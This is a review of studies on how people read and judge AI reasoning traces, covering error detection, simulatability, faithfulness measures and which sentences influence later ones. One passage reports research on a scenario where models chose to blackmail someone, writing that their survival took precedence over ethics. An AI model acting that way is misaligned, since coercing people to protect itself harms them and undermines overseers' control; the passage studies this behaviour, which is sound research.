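Rationales from different models vary in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what misleads readers. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted specific errors in chains of thought and varied how confident the chains sounded. Each of their 800 US crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a chain of thought and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The verdict matched the benchmark's label in half the cases.

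GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images, wrote the clean chains, and the researchers checked them for errors. They then made three kinds of flawed chain. Some omitted a necessary step, some contradicted an earlier claim, and some added a hallucinated detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They also reworded chains to sound hedged, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious".

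Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Chain | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

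About 60% of participants who saw an omission failed to report it, and their group's agreement was almost as high as for clean chains. Some may have had no reason to object because they supplied the missing step themselves, as most readers would with the remark about moisture in caves. But readers probably encounter omissions often, because these were the most common kind of error when Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label errors in unaltered chains from six models.

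Participants were more willing to report an error when they were likely to reject the verdict, but they were hardly better at recognizing one. With clean chains, 27% reported an error when the verdict conflicted with the benchmark's label, but only 4% did when it matched. Subtracting these false alarm rates from the rates for flawed chains gives a rough measure of how well people could tell the two apart. For contradictions, the difference was 51 points with a matching verdict (55% minus 4%) and 55 points with a conflicting one (82% minus 27%). For omissions, the differences were 27 and 21 points, respectively.

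Confident wording reduced error reports to 40.5%, from 47.0% for neutral and 50.4% for hedged wording. It had no significant effect on agreement or trust. The three error-report rates average about 46%, below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed chain, so they appear to include chains without errors. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. However, the effect was largest for omissions, so confident wording also seems to have made readers miss real errors.

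Participants who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to those for clean chains. Those who reported one averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Missing the error may have kept trust high, but people who already agreed with the verdict may also have read the chain less critically. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers couldn't control which errors people noticed.

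Park and colleagues define high reliance as a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. Participants missed the error and showed high reliance in 27.5% of omission cases, 14.5% of contradiction cases and 13.0% of hallucination cases. An appendix splits these rates by verdict and gives 42% and 35% for omissions, which cannot average to 27.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The ratings also measure only opinions. Participants never had to make a decision using the model's advice, which would be a stronger test of overreliance.

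### Response length and long traces

People may also overlook an error in the answer when the reasoning before it is sound. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's responses to 15 questions from a critical thinking test. Each response contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged, so a careful reader could notice that the two didn't match.

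| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: participants judged it correctly | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Incorrect: participants judged it correctly | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |

In estimates from a statistical model of the results, participants detected wrong conclusions less often than they would have by chance, with both short and long responses. Some did notice the problem, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But according to Friedman and colleagues, people tended to defer to the conclusion.

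The apparent advantage of medium length is less certain. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length after generating them. Each group therefore contains different questions, and only seven responses were wrong. For wrong responses, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 36% to 71% for medium length and 17% to 49% for long ones. The study provides stronger evidence that people accept wrong conclusions than that any particular length prevents this.

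Even the longest of these responses is far shorter than a reasoning model's trace, which can run to hundreds of steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about how they inspect such traces. Eight of them reviewed traces sometimes or often. The participants read a trace that contained errors, tried to find the faulty steps and described their difficulties.

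One user first asked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another focused on key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Several found the trace too long and wanted a summary. They also lost track of which premises supported which conclusions, especially when the model revised an earlier step or jumped to a new one. Readers who lose track in this way may have little choice but to trust the final answer.

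Some users checked claims by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew. This disadvantages people who lack the relevant knowledge, though they most need an explanation. The survey was small and relied on users' own accounts, so it doesn't show how many errors they would normally find. Chen and colleagues then built a tool that flags doubtful steps and shows the premises behind each one. Based on interviews with 16 people, they report that it helped users find errors and their causes.

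### How an average gain can hide harm

A chain can raise people's accuracy on average and still lower it on the questions that the model gets wrong. Readers who follow a convincing chain end up with its answer whether or not it is right, so they gain more than they lose if the model is usually right.

Suppose the model answers a share p of the questions correctly. Let A_r be people's accuracy with the chain when the model is right, and A_w their accuracy with it when the model is wrong. B_r and B_w are their accuracies on the same two groups of questions without any help. The measured utility of the chains is then

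p(A_r − B_r) + (1 − p)(A_w − B_w)

For example, let A_r be 80% and A_w be 31%, which are close to the results for long responses in Friedman and colleagues' study. That study had no group without explanations, so assume that people alone would answer 60% of both groups of questions correctly. If the model is right 80% of the time, the chains raise overall accuracy by

0.80 × 20 − 0.20 × 29 = 10.2 percentage points

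However, people's accuracy falls from 60% to 31% on the questions the model gets wrong. If a better model were right 95% of the time, the average gain would grow to about 17.6 points, but each wrong answer would be as misleading as it is now. The average gain would become a loss only if the model were right less than about 59% of the time.

B_r and B_w will often differ, because questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. If people could rarely answer the questions the model got wrong, a misleading chain could lower their accuracy only slightly. A researcher therefore has to measure all four accuracies, and none of these studies reports them all. Joshi and colleagues had people answer with and without rationales, but their published shares combine questions the model got right with those it got wrong. Friedman and colleagues separated right and wrong responses but had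 no condition without an explanation. Park and colleagues varied whether the verdict was correct, but they measured error reports and ratings, not people's own answers.

The study also needs enough wrong model answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 questions will contain only about ten on which it is wrong. Researchers can include extra wrong answers, as Friedman and colleagues did with seven of their 15 responses. Researchers who do this must then weight the results for right and wrong answers by how often each occurs in normal use, or the average will make the chains look more harmful than they are.

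Even these four accuracies would not isolate the effect of the reasoning if readers also saw the model's answer, since someone might choose "toenails" only because the model did. Another group should see the answer without the chain. If this group rejected "toenails" more often than people who also read an argument for it, the argument itself would be misleading readers.

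## Whether an explanation lets people predict the model

When a user asked GPT-4 "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", it answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered no.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a test of simulatability. A person reads a model's explanation of its answer to one question and infers how the model will answer related questions, which the researchers call counterfactuals. Unlike in the studies of measured utility, the reader has to predict the model's answer, even if it is wrong.

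### Precision and generality

A language model writes the related questions. The reader sees the original question, answer and explanation, and either infers the model's answer to each related question or states that the explanation doesn't settle it. The researchers then put the related questions to the model. Precision is the share of inferences that match its answers:

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ_(x′∈C*) 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

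C* is the set of related questions for which the reader could infer an answer. For each question x′ in this set, h(x′) is the reader's inferred answer and o(x′) is the model's answer. The term in brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The first row of the table is the real failure, and the other rows are invented.

| Related question | Reader infers | Model answers | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
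| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it hard to get a ham sandwich in Marrakesh? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do most Moroccan restaurants serve bacon? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it hard to find a hotel in Casablanca? | Cannot infer | Yes or no | Not counted |

Precision is 2/3, or about 67%. It counts only the questions whose answers readers could infer from the explanation, so it excludes the hotel question. An explanation that supports only a few safe predictions can therefore still score 100%. In the main set of related questions for StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions used in the previous section, readers could infer an answer to about 59% of the questions.

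Generality measures how varied the questions in C* are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, based on shared words or on a language model's representation of each sentence. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions, though it is false. Generality had almost no correlation with precision.

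Annotators can disagree about what an explanation implies. When a model's explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some annotators thought they could infer its answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it would compare lifespans again. Others objected that the explanation mentioned neither turtles nor sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to infer an answer only if the explanation entailed one. Annotators had to accept the explanation's claims even when they were false, and use their own knowledge to fill gaps. For example, if an explanation includes the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators who know that pigs are omnivores should predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use them.

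### Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The annotators were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying exam. Three of them judged each related question. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.504 on StrategyQA but only 0.265 on the second task, in which the model chooses the more helpful of two replies to an online post. GPT-4 agreed with the workers on the second task slightly better than they agreed with one another, so the researchers used GPT-4 in place of the workers there, and only the StrategyQA scores below come from people.

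| Precision (%) | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, explanation after answer | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, explanation after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the better reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's. Chains of thought had no clear advantage over explanations written after the answer, although a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it.

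The researchers also checked that the test could detect bad explanations. They took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so readers were clearly relying on the explanations.

However, a precision of about 80% doesn't show how much readers learned from an explanation, because nobody made predictions without one. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the related questions were equally hard for them, a reader who ignored the explanation and always gave the true answer would have matched the models' answers about 76% of the time.

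### Plausible explanations were no more precise

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. For each input, the researchers calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across four explanations, two from each model. The correlation averaged 0.012 across inputs (0.021 when calculated from ranks), so the plausibility ratings gave almost no indication of which explanation would best help people predict the model.

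Noisy ratings can hide a real correlation, but the researchers conclude that noise doesn't explain the correlation of 0.012. Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, which is far higher and would not have happened if they had rated more or less at random.

That comparison covers only the plausibility ratings, since the paper gives no equivalent figure for precision, which rests on a handful of related questions per explanation. A standard formula shows how much this could matter:

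observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, where 1 means no noise. If reliability is 0.388 for plausibility and a very pessimistic 0.1 for precision, an observed correlation of 0.012 implies a true correlation of only about 0.06. Noise of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain the weak correlation.

The finding may not hold for explanations of very different quality. All four explanations came from fairly capable models and were written to justify the models' own answers. Including the explanations of rejected answers, which were much less precise and probably less convincing, might well have produced a positive correlation.

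More fluent wording doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict other models' answers to questions about short passages. An explanation that used a fixed template to quote the sentence that most influenced Llama 3's answer raised accuracy by 16.9 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was 1.7 points, though the rewriting may also have removed useful details.

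### A positive correlation across models

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) found in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* that plausibility and faithfulness rose together. They measured faithfulness by activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another.

In one of their examples, the model reads that two girls are in a room with blue curtains and has to decide whether the curtains could be red. The researchers change "blue" to "red" so that the correct answer changes. They then copy the internal state for one word at one layer from the original run into the altered run, and measure how far the probability of the original output recovers:

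effect of a state = p(original output, after copying) − p(original output, altered run)

The researchers repeat this for each layer and for each word from the change onward, producing one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which runs from −1 to 1. A high score means the same internal states mattered for both outputs.

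Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 100 examples per task. GPT-4o rated plausibility on two of the three tasks, and its ratings correlated positively with the faithfulness score on both. They urge caution because of the small sample. Each correlation appears to use one average per model, which would give it only six data points. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

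This result is compatible with a near-zero correlation between plausibility and faithfulness across individual explanations. Better models may write explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful on average, even if the more plausible of two explanations for the same question is no more faithful. The Gemma versions trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on both measures. A user deciding whether to believe a particular explanation needs the comparison between individual explanations.

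The plausibility ratings also measured different things. GPT-4o was given human-written explanations for reference, and one of its six rating questions asked whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making. GPT-4o couldn't observe that decision-making, so its plausibility score included a guess about faithfulness.

The faithfulness score also differs from precision, because it is calculated without checking the explanation's content. One explanation in the curtains example was that the sentence gave no information about the curtains' colour. This is false, but the explanation scored 0.74, well above every model's average on that task. The same words had evidently mattered for both the answer and the explanation, but a reader who believed the explanation would misunderstand why the model answered no.

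### Predictions with and without an explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

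Some participants changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one because a detail in the explanation seemed relevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. In the same study, they raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so explanations that help a language model may not help people.

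This matters for the largest recent study, which used only language models as predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the related questions changed one or two details of the profile. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

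normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The models' explanations gave gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, it had the car swerve.

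Much of the gain remained when predictors saw an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was then 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanation. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to self-knowledge. The rest could come from information about the task that any competent explanation would provide. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in their study of passages. Llama 3's chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama 3's own answers and by 18.2 points in predicting other models' answers.

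### Summaries and medical advice

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators check for pieces of information, because readers can't predict the exact wording of a long response. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points. For example, if an explanation said that a news summary should include the key event and a quotation, annotators checked whether a new article contained both and whether the model's summary of it did too. Precision was the share of points that appeared in the model's new output.

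| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation after answer | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, explanation after answer | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs to which the whole explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |

The method worked less well for medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo often missed or misclassified points, for instance by listing a suggested cause, "possible heat-induced asthma", as a symptom. It also had trouble writing new patient questions that preserved every detail the explanation relied on.

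Low precision may also reflect a sensible change in the advice. Limpijankit and colleagues describe a user with chest pain during exercise who adds that they recently started a high-caffeine supplement. The model should then give different advice, even if its first explanation was accurate. The high scores for summaries are hard to interpret without a comparison group, since most people would expect a news summary to include the key event even without reading the explanation.

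### Prediction and process

Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation's usefulness for predicting the model as a measure of its faithfulness. Hong and Roth do not, pointing out that an explanation can improve predictions without describing the model's internal decision process. Their position fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

A model might answer questions about fungus from word associations but explain that fungus grows only where it is moist. Readers would predict from this explanation that the model says yes to damp basements and rainforests. The model would say yes because those words often occur near "fungus" in text, so precision could be 100% even though the explanation is false. A question about a completely dry cave might reveal this, since the explanation implies no while the association between "fungus" and "cave" favours yes. The test can reveal a false explanation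 only if the explanation and the real process lead to different answers on some of the related questions.

Even a well-chosen question tests only a claim about behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3, when coding, misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses if the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 if they were named "a" and "b". This is strong evidence that the names caused the error, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model, so Karvonen and colleagues explicitly limit their explanations to behaviour.

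A failed prediction doesn't prove that an explanation was unfaithful. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model's explanation gives a pea's weight as about 1 gram, and the related question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. A reader who knows that a bill also weighs about 1 gram would predict yes. But a model that overestimated the bill's weight would answer no while still following the reasoning it had given. Chen and colleagues accepted this risk because checking the model's factual assumptions for every question would take too long.

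The model may also answer inconsistently. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Mayne and colleagues tested, sometimes gives an answer other than its most likely one. They calculated that someone who always predicted the most likely answer would therefore achieve a normalized gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

An accurate account of how a model reaches its answers may be too complicated for a person to use to predict them. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights completely determine its behaviour, but nobody could read them and predict its next answer.

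## Whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones

A reader may predict a model's answers correctly and still be wrong about which parts of its text mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed people a reasoning model's text and asked them to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion would have changed what the model wrote at a later point. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options.

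The researchers treat the ability to tell which steps influenced later ones as necessary for understanding how a model uses its text. Readers must identify these dependencies correctly to reconstruct the process, but they may still misunderstand what the model does with each sentence.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

The 30 texts came from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which each solved the same 15 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Another language model split the texts into sentences.

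To find out whether a candidate sentence s_c influenced a later target sentence s_t, the researchers removed s_c, kept everything else before the target, and had the model write the next sentence again:

s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1)) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1) without s_c)

M gives the next sentence the model writes after the question q and the sentences shown, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. If the target is the tenth sentence, the procedure deletes each of the first eight sentences separately. The researchers did not delete the sentence immediately before the target because, they explain, the model would write it again.

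The researchers had the models always choose the most probable next token, so any change had to come from the deletion. A language model then rated how similar the old and new targets were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as influence and 8 or more as no influence, and left out the cases in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

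Each of the 50 test questions listed one influential sentence and three randomly chosen sentences without influence. The researchers balanced the set so that the correct answer appeared about equally often in each position. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence.

One question used Qwen's text about sheep. Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The task is to find the total.

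| Sentence | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Opening words, then the fact about Toulouse | |
| 3 | "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle." | A |
| 4–5 | The question again, including Seattle's 20 sheep, and a remark about working step by step | |
| 6 | "First, let me note down the information given." | B |
| 7 | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | C |
| 8 | "That's straightforward." | D |
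| 9 | The fact about Charleston again | |
| Target | "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." | |

The hint was that the target would instead begin "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has". The correct answer is C, but at least half of the participants chose A.

### Scores and background

Levy and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the top scorers earned a bonus. Everyone answered all 50 questions, taking a median of 44 seconds per question. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%, with a mean of 29.0% (29.3% in the paper's abstract).

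Participants' backgrounds made no significant difference to their accuracy. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or maths averaged 28%, and those without one averaged 30%. The 68 participants who already knew about reasoning texts scored 29%, and the other 12 scored 30%. How often people used AI, how well they expected to do and how long they spent on a question didn't predict accuracy either. The researchers infer that even exceptional ability would give no advantage, but their evidence doesn't show this. They didn't recruit people who study how language models work internally, who might know, for example, that a filler phrase can change what comes next.

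Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so participants tended to prefer the wrong sentences in those texts. The statistical test for the difference between models accounted for variation between participants but not between questions. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could explain much of the gap. Recruiting more participants would give a more precise score for these 50 questions but wouldn't show how readers would do on others.

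### Agreement on the wrong sentence

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, which would practically never happen if they were guessing. That option was correct on only 10 of the 25 questions (40%, though the abstract gives 42%). On the other 15, it was a sentence whose deletion had made no real difference.

Agreement may still have carried some information, since 40% is higher than the average individual score. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would get 10 or more of 25 questions right about 7% of the time. Support from half the participants is also a low standard for agreement. If half choose one option and the rest divide evenly among the other three, two people picked at random will agree only a third of the time. But a stricter standard doesn't seem to help, because Levy and colleagues report that accuracy fell as they required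 more participants to agree.

Annotators may agree that one sentence supports another because they read in the same way, looking for stated premises and ignoring filler as they would in a text by a person. Their agreement is good evidence of what the text conveys, which is what matters for judging validity. But even a high kappa isn't evidence that the model used the sentence. Expert labels of unfaithfulness may also reflect how the experts read the text rather than what the model used.

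Nobody appears to have repeated the test with new readers. The nearest independent evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, whose annotators agreed closely on how the steps of a trace connect. Lee's team compared connections of this kind with a causal measure: how much the word probabilities in a later step change when the model's access to an earlier step is blocked. On QwQ-32B's competition maths traces, the measure predicted the connections better than chance, but not significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps. A language model had labelled most of these connections, and its errors may explain part of the mismatch.

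### When the same content appears twice

The popular answer to the sheep question, A, was an understandable mistake. The target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four, and sentence 3 includes the fact that Charleston has four times as many. Participants who chose A probably recognized that the target depends on this fact and concluded that the model needed sentence 3. But the fact is also in the problem and in sentence 9, so the model could write the same target without sentence 3.

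Deleting one sentence can miss the influence of its content. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the target, removing each in turn changes nothing, so neither appears to have had any influence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step rarely affected whether the model could still reach the right answer, and attributes this to redundancy in the chain. One remedy, used in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), is to test a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered. A step that only repeats earlier content may make no difference in the first test but a clear difference in the second.

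Deleting a sentence can change the target even when the same information appears elsewhere. Seattle's 20 sheep are mentioned in the problem and sentence 4 as well as in sentence 7, but deleting sentence 7 still changed the target.

The model may also restore what the researchers removed. In a question about an interrupted download, the influential sentence was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted it, the model's new text began "Let me break it down step by step." The model might then have continued much as before and reached the original target later, but the researchers compared only the text at the target's original position.

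In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistently a sentence's content returns after they remove it. They replace the sentence, have the model rewrite the rest of the text, and intervene again whenever similar content reappears. A sentence's resilience is the number of interventions needed to eliminate its content. In a scenario where a model can blackmail someone, all types of sentence seemed about equally important when they measured only the effect of replacing a sentence once. When they eliminated the content completely, sentences that set out a plan stood out as the most influential.

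### Whether the questions were unusually hard

The test was easier than judging a real trace because the maths was simple, the researchers had removed borderline cases, the wrong options weren't designed to mislead, and participants needed to find only one influential sentence and had a hint. Levy and colleagues therefore consider their result a lower bound on the mismatch between readers and models.

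The test was also harder because it excluded the sentence just before the target, which is often the one a reader would most naturally connect with it. Readers also had to pick the step that was "crucial" to the target. The instructions defined this as a step whose absence would change the target, but the word could easily make people look for a logical premise.

Following the logic did not help participants answer some questions. In one, DeepSeek-R1 calculates that 16 discounted glasses cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that influenced this was the opening one, "Okay, let's see." When it was removed, the model wrote "Therefore, the total cost should be" instead. Most participants chose a sentence that calculated the discount.

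This result may partly reflect the fact that the models always output the most probable token. Suppose a model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.41 and "Therefore" 0.40. Almost any change to the text could reverse their order, and the whole sentence would then change. An earlier sentence that raised the probability of "Wait" from 0.50 to 0.90 would have far more influence, but the test would miss it because "Wait" would still be the most probable token after the sentence was deleted. Macar and colleagues argue that researchers should sample many continuations because a single one is inadequate for causal claims.

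Different measures of influence can also produce different results. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) interrupted a model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. By this measure, calculations mattered most. They also let the model continue freely 100 times with a sentence and 100 times without it. By that measure, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt mattered more, probably because a plan often determines the calculations that follow. Scores from free continuations had a correlation of only about 0.20 with scores from blocking the model's attention to a sentence, though the researchers consider this substantial for two noisy measures of partly different things. A reader who does poorly against one causal measure might therefore do better against another.

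It is also possible that the text doesn't contain enough information for anyone to find the influential steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined this with language models as judges. They define a step's importance as its advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

Each probability is an estimate from 50 new continuations. One geometry solution contains two similar remarks about whether the model has made an error. The first had no effect on the probability of reaching the original answer. The second led to finding a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

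Capable judges identified important steps more accurately than a baseline based only on how common such steps are, but they fell well short of the best score that measurement noise would allow. Training a judge for the task helped considerably with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. Every text in the human study led to a correct answer, so its participants may have faced the harder case. Du and colleagues also found that responses to easier problems, including GSM8K's, were less likely to contain any step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer. Many influences that participants missed may therefore have affected only the model's next sentence.

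Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) suggest in *State over Tokens* why the text might mislead readers. They compare a reasoning model to someone who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word to a whiteboard each time. The words have to help that person continue, but an observer may misread them. For example, a program could compute the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but write each number with 10 added, as long as it subtracted 10 before each calculation. The example doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen uses such a code.

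The researchers acknowledge that the human study tested only two models, one kind of easy problem, single sentences and one direct dependency per question. They expect the main result to hold in other subjects, but haven't tested this.

### Whether readers need to know the causes

Someone who only wants to check an answer doesn't need the model's own reasons, as with eQASC's two-sentence chains, and a faithful trace could still make an error hard to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies whether the way reasoning is presented helps people inspect an answer, verify it and decide how far to trust it, rather than whether the reasoning is faithful.

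Causes matter more when someone reads a trace to learn why a model misbehaved. In the blackmail scenario, some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues could eliminate these sentences after only about one to four interventions, and their absence made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. A developer could naturally conclude from such sentences that self-preservation was the motive, train the model to stop writing about its survival, and find that it blackmailed people just as often.

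## Traces that train a model well and traces that people find clear

Developers also use reasoning traces to train other models, and the traces that work best for this may be unpleasant to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained models on four kinds of trace and had people rate each kind. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, but people rated them least interpretable on every dimension.

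### Four traces for the same question

The questions come from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. Each question includes a list of dated statements about a person. One asks which employer Stine Bosse also worked for while she was at a company called TDC, from September 2004 to February 2006. Two employers on the list fit, Tryg and Alka, both from 2002 to 2011.

| Kind of trace | Source | Trace for the Bosse question |
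|---|---|---|
| R1 trace | DeepSeek-R1, keeping only traces with a correct answer | Checks nine employers one by one, then debates whether "which employer" allows two answers |
| Summary | GPT-4o-mini, told to condense the R1 trace to under 100 words | Gives the dates for TDC, Tryg and Alka and accepts both employers |
| Explanation | GPT-4o-mini, given the question, R1 trace and answer | Goes through the employers again and speculates about what the user wants |
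| Correct trace | A program that fills in a template | Names the time relation ("during") and quotes the two relevant statements |

The researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace paired with correct answers. They then tested the models on 950 new questions, with each model writing its own trace before answering.

### Accuracy after training

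R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the smallest Llama model gained the most from them. Correct traces did worse than summaries and explanations for all four models. The paper shows these results in a bar chart and doesn't give the size of the gaps in its text.

Some exact accuracies are available for training on correct traces. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared this with training on answers alone and training on deliberately incorrect traces. The incorrect traces named the wrong time relation and quoted irrelevant statements but were still paired with the right answer.

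| Accuracy on CoTemp QA (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers alone | 60.33 | 44.65 | 82.88 |
| Trained on correct traces | 52.88 | 39.55 | 82.02 |
| Trained on incorrect traces | 63.88 | 45.58 | 79.30 |

In the first study, R1 traces also outperformed the incorrect traces on these three models. If both papers report the same training runs, the figures above imply that R1 traces beat correct ones by more than 11 points on Qwen3-1.7B and more than 6 points on Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama-3.1-8B, they show only that the lead was between 0 and 18 points. They give no lower limit for R1 traces' lead over summaries and explanations.

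The correct traces were poor training data for this task, since all three models in the table did better with no traces. One possible reason is that the template puts the time relation before any dates, so the model has to classify the question first. An R1 trace instead compares the dates before it reaches a conclusion. After training on the correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation only 47% of the time, less than the 65% it would have scored by always writing "during".

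The order also depends on the dataset. On questions people had typed into Bing, Qwen3-1.7B reached 26.3% with correct traces, 20.3% with incorrect ones and 3.4% with answers alone. On bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises, both smaller models did best with answers alone.

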